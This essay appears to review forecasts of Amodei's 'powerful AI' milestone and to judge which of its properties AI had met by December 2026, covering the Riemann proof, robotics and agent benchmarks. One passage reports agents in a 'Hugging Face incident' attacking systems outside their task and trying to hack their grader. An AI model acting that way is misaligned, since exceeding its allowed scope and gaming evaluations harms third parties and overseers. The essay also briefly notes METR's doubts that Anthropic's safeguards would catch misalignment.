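Lifland and colleagues took METR's finding to mean that AI's help alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be, a level that AI 2027 reached five months later in its timeline. They used several methods to turn this into a date for a Superhuman AI Researcher:

- Extending the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing promising experiments, gave July or September 2027.
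- Extending the growth in how much faster staff say AI makes them gave mid-2028.
- Extending Anthropic's data on how far AI has automated its research tasks gave late 2027.
- Running their full model, and keeping only the simulated futures that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up in November, gave a median of February 2027. The date moved later when they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May.

The results agree fairly well, but they rely heavily on evidence from one company, so their agreement is much less reassuring than agreement between independent sources. Even the most aggressive version of the project's model had given less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. Such a surprising result might mean that the model was wrong, as the forecasters concluded, or that the 1.7 figure is too high, which would be consistent with METR's wide range of estimates.

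*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that it is too high. Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings at first, but then noticed that METR had not ruled out faster growth in the computing power Anthropic uses for experiments as another cause. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. He cites a model by Greenblatt in which doubling the usual growth of this computing power makes progress 1.24 times as fast, even if AI helps no more than before.

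Tadepalli also doubts that AI speeds up researchers as much as some of them say. In informal polls at Anthropic, staff reported speed-ups of as much as 12 times. He calculated that if the speed-up were even sevenfold, Anthropic should prefer to lose 98% of its researchers rather than its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about a similar trade, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to use the latest AI instead of an older model. He calculated that this implies researchers work only about 1.3 times as fast, and that overall progress is only 10–12% faster. He thinks the true effect is larger, but not by much. The two questions differ slightly, because OpenAI's compares the latest AI with an older model rather than with no AI.

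A more basic disagreement concerns what happens after AI research is automated. Suppose "likely" means a 75% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. A 50% chance of TED-AI before 2028 would then require

0.50 / 0.75 ≈ 67%

as the chance that an AI able to take over AI research leads to one that beats top experts at nearly everything before the year is out. Mowshowitz also expects the second to follow quickly. Tadepalli points out that METR's findings are about AI research and provide no evidence on this step, which could depend on collecting data in other fields. The same gap matters for Amodei's forecast. Powerful AI has to outdo laureates in biology and writing too, so a fully automated AI laboratory would not meet the definition by itself.

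These forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. The AI Futures Project explicitly adopted that assumption in August, after being unclear about it before. Its dates are therefore estimates of how soon AI could arrive, and the date when it is actually expected to arrive should be somewhat later.

Patel has also changed his view. In February he asked Amodei why anyone should expect powerful AI so soon, but by November, according to Mowshowitz, he expected superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz himself would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to a Superhuman AI Researcher existed by the end of 2028. In January he had put the chance of powerful AI by the end of 2027 at less than 10%. His two estimates could be consistent, because a Superhuman AI Researcher is an easier milestone than powerful AI.

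### Greenblatt and the expert panel

In the November 2025 Redwood Research article, Greenblatt said that powerful AI by early 2027 would probably require a breakthrough that made progress much faster than the trend. He still thought AI at least that capable was "plausible" within five years and more likely than not within ten. If the total chance over ten years were 50%, with the same chance each year, the chance by January 2028, when the window in Amodei's January essay closes, would be about 14%. So Greenblatt does disagree with Amodei's "decent chance", but by less than the 6% suggests, because that figure is for a date about a year earlier.

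Greenblatt seems to have revised his dates in 2026. In a comment under the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, someone who appears to be him said his views were close to Lifland's, but with an earlier date for automated coding and a later one for TED-AI. The commenter added that these views weren't very stable. The TED-AI date was probably in the 2030s, and the comment predates METR's assessment of Anthropic.

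The Forecasting Research Institute polled its panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The panel includes AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting world events. The institute asked them for the chance that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that AGI existed, and for the year this would happen if it did.

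The wording makes the dates later in two ways. A company would have to sell the system, and over half the panel would have to recognise what it could do. Also, 2050 is the median only for futures in which AGI arrives this century. If an expert gave that an 80% chance, the probability of AGI by 2050 would be

0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

and the expert's overall median would be later than 2050. On the other hand, the system only has to reach the top tenth of professionals, while Amodei's has to surpass the best people in most fields. Requiring this in every non-physical occupation makes the panel's milestone harder again, since one stubborn occupation could delay it for years. But it's difficult to see how differences in wording could account for more than two decades. Most of the panel simply expects slower progress.

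That expectation has been a poor guide to AI's abilities so far. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These problems are some of the hardest open questions in mathematics. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formally validating the result could take several years. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for such a result was about 2054.

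Todd, who is on the panel, also compared its shorter-range forecasts with what happened. Most panellists expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it got there in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but the two companies reached $100 billion by July. Of the groups he compared, superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most.

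Another group of forecasters predicted AI's abilities a year ahead fairly well, while the panel badly underestimated them. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined the group's survey forecasts of benchmark scores at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult maths problems, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Respondents were also fairly close on most of the other tests, though they were 20 percentage points too low on one about hacking. Todd had told the panel to expect 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and he was more optimistic than most of its members.

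Among the panel's experts who answered both surveys, the share who thought AI would most likely be the "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53% in nine months. The panel last gave its dates before the summer's mathematics results and METR's November assessment, so its medians would probably be earlier today. Its record of forecasting AI abilities is a good reason to discount the 2050 date. Its record on the economy is better, because most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on output or employment by now.

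### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who worked together at Princeton, object to the idea of a country of geniuses arriving at some date. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change nearly everything. A new method has to become a useful product, then people have to start using it, and then organisations have to change how they work. Electric motors did little for factories' productivity until owners redesigned their buildings around them, about forty years after the first power stations.

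Their argument also applies to the technology itself. Much of the skill in a job comes from doing it, and in medicine or driving, mistakes made while learning can kill people. Self-driving cars therefore improved in cautious stages, however well the software did in tests. If most valuable skills are like this, more computing power will not produce them quickly.

Narayanan and Kapoor also reject comparing AI systems with people working without help, because people have always become more capable by using tools and will have AI tools too. They argue that the important question is how much power a system has over its surroundings, and that people and institutions can choose how much to give it. They expect many jobs to turn into supervising and directing AI.

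Amodei accepts a lag of a few years, whereas they expect one of decades. The evidence so far is mixed. According to Todd, AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, which is a small share but more than the 4% most forecasters had expected. The forecast of decades also assumes that people do most of the reorganising. An AI system that could do a manager's or engineer's job could redesign a company around itself, which electric motors could not do for factories.

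Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* predicts that AI will become superhuman before society has finished adopting human-level AI. If so, Narayanan and Kapoor could be right that each generation of AI takes decades to spread, and AI could still pass Amodei's threshold early in that process.

### Doubts about language models

Other critics think language models are the wrong kind of system. Yann LeCun, a neural-network pioneer who long led AI research at Meta, argues that a model trained mainly on text learns how people describe the world but not how actions change it, so it can't plan reliably. He wants systems that learn by predicting what happens next in video and other sensory data. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argues that language models are unreliable on problems unlike their training examples and need to be combined with software that reasons by explicit rules.

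Progress in mathematics has weakened these doubts. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted that AI would advance rapidly in mathematics, and Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". Todd reports that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. It is no longer plausible that such systems can only rearrange what they have read.

However, a proof can be checked and requires no knowledge of the physical world. LeCun's objection is strongest for work such as running a laboratory, where a wrong prediction can do harm and no proof-checker can catch it in advance. A system that isn't a language model could still meet Amodei's definition of powerful AI. But if someone must first invent that system, his reason for expecting powerful AI within one or two years no longer applies.

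### Is a country too small an image?

Several people who replied to Amodei's January essay thought his forecast was too modest, because he writes as if progress would more or less stop once the "country of geniuses" exists. Geniuses who work on AI would presumably build something much smarter than themselves, and a million copies today could become trillions. On this view, an adviser who prepares for a country of 50 million is preparing for a stage that may last only months.

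Astral Codex Ten gives one reason to expect a short stage. In many fields, AI went from worse than a child to expert level in a few years, and the remaining distance from an expert to the greatest genius is smaller. The article cites chess and Go, where computers beat everyone not long after they began to beat professionals. Go is a much better example, because that step took less than two years. In chess, a computer first beat a grandmaster in a tournament in 1988 but did not defeat the world champion in a match until 1997. The article also lists possible causes of a longer gap, including a shortage of computing power.

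Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the date at which AI automates AI research from what happens next. The second question depends on whether AI's improvements to itself keep getting larger when the supply of computing power stays the same. Suppose one round of improvement makes possible another round r times as large. If r is less than 1, a first gain of g leads to a total of

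g / (1 − r)

If r is 0.5, the total is twice the first gain, and if r is 0.9, the total is ten times the first gain. If r is 1 or more, the gains keep adding up until something else stops them. Davidson thinks METR's assessment is strong evidence for earlier automation and moderate evidence for an accelerating loop afterwards, though he calls his views tentative.

Amodei expects r to be fairly small because experiments, data and institutions limit even very intelligent systems. Nobody has measured it well enough to rule out either view. But other readers of the essay gave a good reason to keep the "country of geniuses" image anyway, which is that something like it would probably come before trillions of superhuman minds. If the critics are right, Amodei's date matters more, because it marks the start of a much larger change.

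### Inside knowledge and commercial interest

A chief executive's forecast draws on evidence that outsiders lack, but he also has a commercial interest in what he predicts. The New Republic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Wants Us to Think He's Building a God* (June 2026) argues that Amodei is "a CEO like any CEO" who wants to write his own rules. It appeared just after Anthropic's valuation had approached $1 trillion and Amodei had published his preferred regulations. The article is mainly about who should set policy, but the same commercial interest applies to his forecast.

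How much weight his forecast deserves depends on whether he would have made it anyway. The odds of early arrival, after hearing the forecast, are

new odds = old odds × P(forecast if AI is near) / P(forecast if it is not)

Suppose a reader starts with a 20% chance of powerful AI by January 2028. If Amodei would predict an early date 90% of the time when powerful AI was near and 60% of the time when it was not, his forecast should raise the reader's estimate to only about 27%. If the 60% were instead 20%, the estimate should rise to 53%. Since 2023, Amodei has been giving dates no more than two or three years ahead, so the first case seems closer to the truth.

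In surveys Anthropic published in October 2026 as *The AI expectations gap*, 91% of responding staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they disagree mainly about future progress. Staff may be better able to predict that progress, because they see new models early and watch how quickly they improve. But people who expect little from AI are unlikely to join Anthropic, and many staff own its shares, so their answers may be biased toward optimism. The staff survey also supports Amodei's date only weakly, because one Nobel-level discovery by 2030 is a much lower standard than outperforming laureates in most fields by early 2028.

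In April the AI Futures Project noted that some company researchers it respected kept predicting automated AI research sooner than it did, and were becoming more insistent. It gave their opinions only a little weight because many other researchers disagreed. Seven months later, after METR examined Anthropic's data from inside the company, the project moved its dates much earlier, towards theirs. METR has no shares to sell, so its finding is better evidence than Amodei's word, and it suggests that the company researchers had noticed something real.

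Company leaders also have a better record than we would expect if commercial motives explained their forecasts. Todd found that they were only slightly too optimistic over the previous 18 months, and that things they expected in six months generally took six to 18. This is a rule of thumb, and Todd had himself argued for early AGI, though he admits that several of his own forecasts were far too slow. Stretching Amodei's "1–2 years" in the same proportion gives one to six years, or January 2027 to January 2032. Errors might not grow in proportion to the length of the forecast, but this correction seems more sensible than ignoring him.

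His advantage is also limited to the technology. Nardo points out in *Forecasting alpha is running out* (2026) that Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* correctly anticipated chatbots and AI agents but was mostly wrong about politics and culture. Amodei may learn what the next model can do from early access to Claude, but he can't learn from it whether governments will let companies train the model after that.

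## Which parts of the definition had been met by December 2026

By December 2026, nobody had publicly shown a system that met Amodei's definition of powerful AI. The definition requires all six properties at once, and the best models fully had only one. They were much closer to having some of the other five than others.

| Property | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Partly met | AI produced mathematics of the highest rank, but nothing comparable in biology, physics or fiction |
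| Interfaces | Partly met | Models had them all but did not use them better than the best people |
| Autonomy | Not met | Agents finished some tasks that take people days but failed at many that take hours |
| Physical control | Met | Models could operate robots, and Amodei sets no standard of skill |
| Copies and speed | Partly met | The largest data centre could run millions of fast copies of a mid-sized model, but not of a very large one |
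| Teamwork | Partly met | Copies worked well on separate tasks, but nobody had shown a very large team doing useful work on one project |

### Mathematics

Amodei's first example of intelligence is proving unsolved theorems. In January 2026 he wrote only that models were "beginning to make progress" on such problems. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the rapid progress that followed. In May, OpenAI announced that a language model had settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, the first somewhat famous problem settled by a language model. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in September and released 706 significant results at once in October.

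The Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem of all, concerns the function

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

which mathematicians extend to complex numbers where the sum itself has no finite value. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that, apart from zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, the function is zero only where the real part of s is exactly 1/2. If that is true, a standard estimate of how many primes lie below x is never wrong by much more than the square root of x. AI had already proved a weaker version, in which the real part only has to stay below some fixed number less than 1. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), human experts had unpacked that proof by October.

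On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day using several proof-checkers.

Alpöge described how he and Claude divided the work. He chose the problem, which he had been preparing for since he was a student. He saw that two ideas from a simplified setting might be combined, and he found where to combine them. "Then Claude began to leave me in awe", he wrote. The proof adapts an older argument that works by counting some zeros several times over, which is hard to imitate with whole numbers. He and Claude considered imitating it with a chain of "theta lifts", an operation from advanced number theory. Claude suggested using √X links to count primes up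 to X, which would mean a thousand links for primes up to a million.

Alpöge admits that he has little mastery of the field the later steps depend on. For those parts he was paraphrasing Claude's summary, which he warned "might make zero sense". So Claude built on his opening idea with a great deal of mathematics that he couldn't have supplied himself.

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, concluded that current AI could not have solved it alone. This case can't show whether that is true, since nobody has reported a comparable attempt without Alpöge. AI needed less human help with other results from the same week. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster way to find the minimum-weight network connecting a set of points, a problem that had been open for decades. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in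 my kitchen*, quotes their statement that AI had "entirely generated" the main ideas, with "minimal human intellectual intervention".

Aaronson also describes the AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP that Anthropic and then OpenAI released on 23 November. The theorem compares two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a grid with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. This change of sign makes the permanent of a larger grid much harder to calculate. A 30-by-30 determinant takes roughly 30³, or 27,000, arithmetic steps, while the best-known general methods for the permanent take about 30 × 2^30, or 32 billion. The two proofs confirm what mathematicians had suspected since the late 1970s, that no method can limit the number of steps for the permanent to a fixed power of the grid's size.

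A week later Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of codes designed to withstand quantum computers, with results found by an internal Claude model. According to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026), three of the papers support the security of some lattice systems and one describes a new attack. The attack runs in quasi-polynomial time on certain lattice problems. For a problem of size n = 1,000, a typical quasi-polynomial algorithm that takes n^(log₂ n) steps needs about 10^30, compared with about 10^301 for an exponential algorithm that takes 2^n. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found that the attack does not break the US standards but expects it to improve.

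By the end of November it was hard to deny that AI could do mathematics at the level of the best mathematicians. Alpöge and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis in six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November. Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had been working on the problem without AI, had a draft proof of more than 900 pages that he said was far from ready. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) thinks people will look back on November as the moment they realised AI had overtaken them in what may be the hardest kind of thinking.

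### Biology, physics and fiction

Marcus's better argument is that success in mathematics may not carry over to other fields. The Riemann proof relied on Lean and mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of checked mathematics that hundreds or perhaps thousands of people had built over several years. Medicine and business have nothing like it. He compares the proof with Deep Blue's defeat of the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, which was astonishing but led to little outside chess.

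Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could destroy humanity, mostly agrees with Marcus about where the methods work. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". This alarms Yudkowsky because AI research belongs in that category, whereas Marcus is unimpressed because most jobs do not.

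OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) provides some evidence from biology. Its general-purpose models designed new proteins, a job scientists normally give to specialised models, by reasoning and writing code. Specialised models still helped to supply sequences and choose candidates. In laboratory tests, the designs showed evidence of binding to all five targets OpenAI tried. About 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News's *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026).

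An 11% success rate is more useful than it sounds. If each design had that chance independently, a laboratory that tested 20 would find at least one that bound with probability

1 − 0.89^20 ≈ 90%

But a protein that sticks to its target may still be toxic or have no useful effect. Protein design is also only one part of biology. A Nobel laureate can decide which disease mechanism is worth targeting and work out why two experiments disagree, and OpenAI's test covered neither skill.

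There is less evidence from physics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, but the prize problem asks for a proof about the equations, not a discovery about real fluids. Hassabis's proposed test, deriving general relativity from what people knew in 1911, would be much closer to a laureate's work. But it would only repeat a known discovery, and a model might have picked up hints of it from its training data.

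Amodei's definition also mentions "extremely good novels", which a proof-checker cannot certify. In February he listed novels among the tasks he was least sure about. The closest thing to evidence from the Riemann project concerns explanation rather than fiction, and it is discouraging. Alpöge had an English version of the proof generated for his own amusement, and it was more than 250,000 pages long. Its first theorem began with the observation that a number other than one half must be either more or less than one half. He thought publishing it would be inappropriate and released only the code.

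A great mathematician who had proved the Riemann hypothesis could also explain the proof. The proof's length alone is a weak objection to it. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Michael Rubinstein confirmed a 76,000-line version, posted five days after the original and less than 1/200 as long. The poor English version is better evidence that a model can be far worse at writing than at proving theorems.

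AI therefore had the intelligence Amodei describes in math, one of the five fields he names. It was also very strong in programming, although models still failed at many real software engineering tasks. Even if programming counts, AI would need to reach that level in at least one more field to meet the "most relevant fields" standard, and it was well short in biology, engineering and writing.

### Screens and robots

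Today's models can already read text, listen, watch video, browse the internet and operate a mouse and keyboard. The definition also requires them to do everything these interfaces allow more skilfully than the most capable people, which is harder. In February Amodei told Patel that scores on OSWorld, a test of everyday tasks on a computer desktop, had risen from perhaps 15% to 65–70% in 15 months. The 2024 OSWorld paper reported that volunteers completed about 72% of the tasks. A model that passed that mark would be as good as those volunteers at routine computer work, but still far below the best people in the world.

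Models improved even faster on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle, while the leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard setup, according to two of Mowshowitz's reviews. Astra scored 100% in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

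The gap between Astra's two scores matters for Amodei's definition because it suggests that the model could already do the reasoning but needed people to set up its working conditions first. A capable new employee can usually work with whatever computer they are given. Still, a rise of at least 69 percentage points in eight months makes it risky to assume that such a weakness will last.

Physical control is the easiest property to satisfy. Artificial Analysis (2026), in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, gave general-purpose language models a simulated humanoid and ten tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra did best and succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. If the episodes were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about

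1.96 × √(0.61 × 0.39 / 100) ≈ 10 percentage points

and it would be wider if success depended mostly on which task the model had drawn.

Specialised models did better on real equipment. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reported that a humanoid robot running Google DeepMind's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. A language model that passes instructions to a robotics model would count, because the definition allows several models to work together. The definition doesn't specify how skilled the AI must be with robots, so on a lenient reading this part had been met. If "control" implies a technician's reliability, it had been partly met.

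### Working alone and working together

Alpöge worked with Claude during the six weeks rather than leaving it to work alone. He describes all-nighters, a physical toll and long periods of "incredible confusion" that they worked through together. OpenAI's automated research intern is closer to what Amodei has in mind. But given how agents did on real work at OpenAI and Epoch AI, a company could not yet give an agent a few weeks' work and expect it to finish.

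Amodei also wants the system to behave "in the way a smart employee would". According to Amodei, the agents in the Hugging Face incident attacked systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the grader evaluating them. An employee who did this would be dismissed, even if the attack was clever.

The same incident is some of the best evidence that copies can cooperate. Amodei writes that the swarm acted as a "fanatically devoted collective", with agents sacrificing themselves for the success of the group. But a cyberattack is easier to divide up than most research, because many agents can probe many targets at the same time and only one has to get in.

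Copies can clearly work on unrelated tasks, which is the other half of the teamwork property. OpenAI's release of 706 mathematical results at once shows how much AI can produce across many separate problems, but not that hundreds of thousands of copies could run one research programme. Anthropic's agents collaborated successfully on the problem of supervising a stronger model, but that was a small project.

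The verdict on the remaining property, copies and speed, depends on the size of a model that doesn't exist yet.

### A country of yes-men

In a March 2025 essay, *The Einstein AI Model*, Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf objected to Amodei's phrase. He thought language models would instead give us a country of "yes-men on servers". Wolf had been an excellent student and was disappointed to find himself a mediocre researcher. Good students answer questions that somebody else has set, whereas a scientist like Copernicus or Einstein asks a question that goes against what everyone else believes. Wolf argued that AI companies were training and testing models like students, by giving them hard problems with known answers.

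The 2026 results refute part of this. The Riemann hypothesis had been unsolved, so a model could not have memorised the answer. Many experts had expected it to remain unsolved for much longer. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested that an AI-assisted proof might come around 2050, and shortly before the announcement the forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was about 2035.

The other half of Wolf's objection still holds. People had already identified each of these questions and agreed that it was important, which is a large part of what Wolf thinks geniuses do. Riemann posed his question in 1859, complexity theorists had been asking about VP and VNP since the late 1970s, and the unit distance conjecture is named after Paul Erdős.

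It's less clear whether the models introduced new ideas in answering the questions. Tao told Patel in March that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that mathematicians have so far found nothing in the proof that amounts to a new type of mathematics. He says he is not a mathematician, but he thinks Claude's approach resembled Deep Blue's brute-force search. Alpöge, however, describes the proof as bringing together ideas from distant parts of number theory, which sounds a lot like the new connection Tao had in mind. Finding a connection that no one had suspected would be seriously creative, even if the ideas it joined were old.

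Mathematicians will need time to judge Wolf's objection. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes the number theorist Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Tao wants his profession to give less credit for being first to a proof and more for digesting it, until each result has its "right proof rather than its first proof". Wolf's objection will look much weaker if the right proof of the Riemann hypothesis contains a concept that mathematicians use everywhere, and stronger if the proof is a very long calculation with familiar tools.

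Choosing a question also requires judging which ones are ready to be answered, and Claude did this badly. After the announcement, someone asked a Claude model that evidently had no information about it how likely such a proof was within 40 days. Mowshowitz reports that it answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". Most human forecasters were also wrong, though Alpöge was not. A mathematician who had taken Claude's advice would have had no reason to attempt the proof. Two other findings also suggest that models have weak research judgment. METR found that none of the tests its models designed was useful, and Anthropic found that models rarely improved on a researcher's good decisions.

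Amodei's definition describes a system that people give tasks to, so none of this counts against the autonomy property. That argument is weaker for intelligence, which he takes to include creativity, and it fails for his hopes for medicine, which depend on AI that can direct research as well as carry it out. A million AIs that only solved the problems they were given would still be very valuable, because science has many good questions that nobody has answered.

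### Greenblatt's schedule for 2026

Greenblatt made his schedule for Redwood Research by shortening the AI 2027 scenario's timeline to 60% of its length. He wanted a way to tell before the deadline whether Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 was on track, though he did not believe the schedule.

| Date | Greenblatt's milestone | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Engineers work 1.8 times as fast, people write very little code by hand, and AI succeeds at most tasks that take an engineer a day | Right about code at Anthropic, too early on tasks |
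| June 2026 | Engineers work almost 3 times as fast, and AI succeeds at most two-week tasks | Speed uncertain, tasks missed |
| September 2026 | Engineers work about 5 times as fast, and AI succeeds at most tasks that take many months and 90% of those that take a few weeks | Speed uncertain, tasks missed by a wide margin |
| October or November 2026 | AI can usually complete huge, easily checked software projects from scratch, such as rewriting the compiler for the Rust programming language in C | Perhaps partly met |
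| December 2026 | AI fully or almost fully automates research engineering | Missed |

The task milestones are the easiest to judge. Greenblatt meant to compare an AI with a human engineer on a random selection of real engineering tasks inside an AI company, where the engineer has the right skills but no special knowledge of the project. OpenAI's November data cover research tasks that its staff delegated to agents, which are fairly similar. The agents succeeded at 46% of tasks of two to four hours, so they had not reached the March milestone of completing most day-long tasks, let alone the September milestone, which involved tasks of many months.

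Low success rates also limit how much faster engineers could be working. Suppose an agent attempts every task, a person redoes each one it fails, and supervising the agent takes no time at all. If the agent succeeds on a share q of the work, the engineer is faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − q)

An engineer would be five times as fast only if q were at least 80%. A failed attempt can still save time if a person can repair it instead of starting again, and agents do better on shorter tasks. Even so, a fivefold speed-up seems unlikely when agents fail more than half the time on half a day's work.

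Anthropic's results are more favourable to the schedule. If engineering made up 46% of AI research work, the share used earlier, engineers working five times as fast would make overall progress about 1.6 times as fast. METR's central estimate of AI's effect at Anthropic by October was slightly higher than that. The estimate is very uncertain, and some of the gain probably came from other parts of the work, but Anthropic's engineers may have been near the speed Greenblatt's schedule gave for September. Greenblatt himself expected engineers to be only about twice as fast by early 2027, which now looks low for Anthropic.

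The Lean version of the Riemann proof is an unexpected candidate for the October or November milestone. Like the Rust example, it was a gigantic piece of code, written from scratch, whose correctness a program could check. A compiler also has to run fast, which the proof did not, and one success with an expert in charge does not show that such attempts would usually succeed. It would still have sounded far-fetched to most people when Greenblatt wrote the schedule.

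Research engineering had not been automated by early December, since people at Anthropic were still directing and reviewing Claude's code. Greenblatt's schedule allowed only about three and a half months between automating research engineering and powerful AI, and even that required very fast acceleration. Powerful AI by March 2027 would therefore require a shorter interval than Greenblatt's, which was already designed to be as fast as Anthropic's prediction implied. With Greenblatt's interval, research engineering would have to be automated by about October 2027 for powerful AI to arrive within the window in Amodei's January essay.

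### "We would know it"

Amodei's test was that if the country of geniuses existed, "we would know it". By that test, it did not exist in December. In November, Amodei was still writing about full recursive self-improvement as something to prevent.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) supports this for the middle of the year. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned Anthropic models was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. That reason would not apply to millions of copies of a system smarter than Nobel laureates. However, METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk, and the strongest mathematical results came four months after the date it assessed.

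The best AI in December was presumably somewhat ahead of anything outsiders could test, since Anthropic's lattice results came from an internal model. A company could also have a much better model than the public knows about. But METR's staff were inside Anthropic until October to look for signs of a country of geniuses, and they reported only faster research. Anthropic could have had one without their reporting it only if it was built in the few weeks after they left or they missed it.
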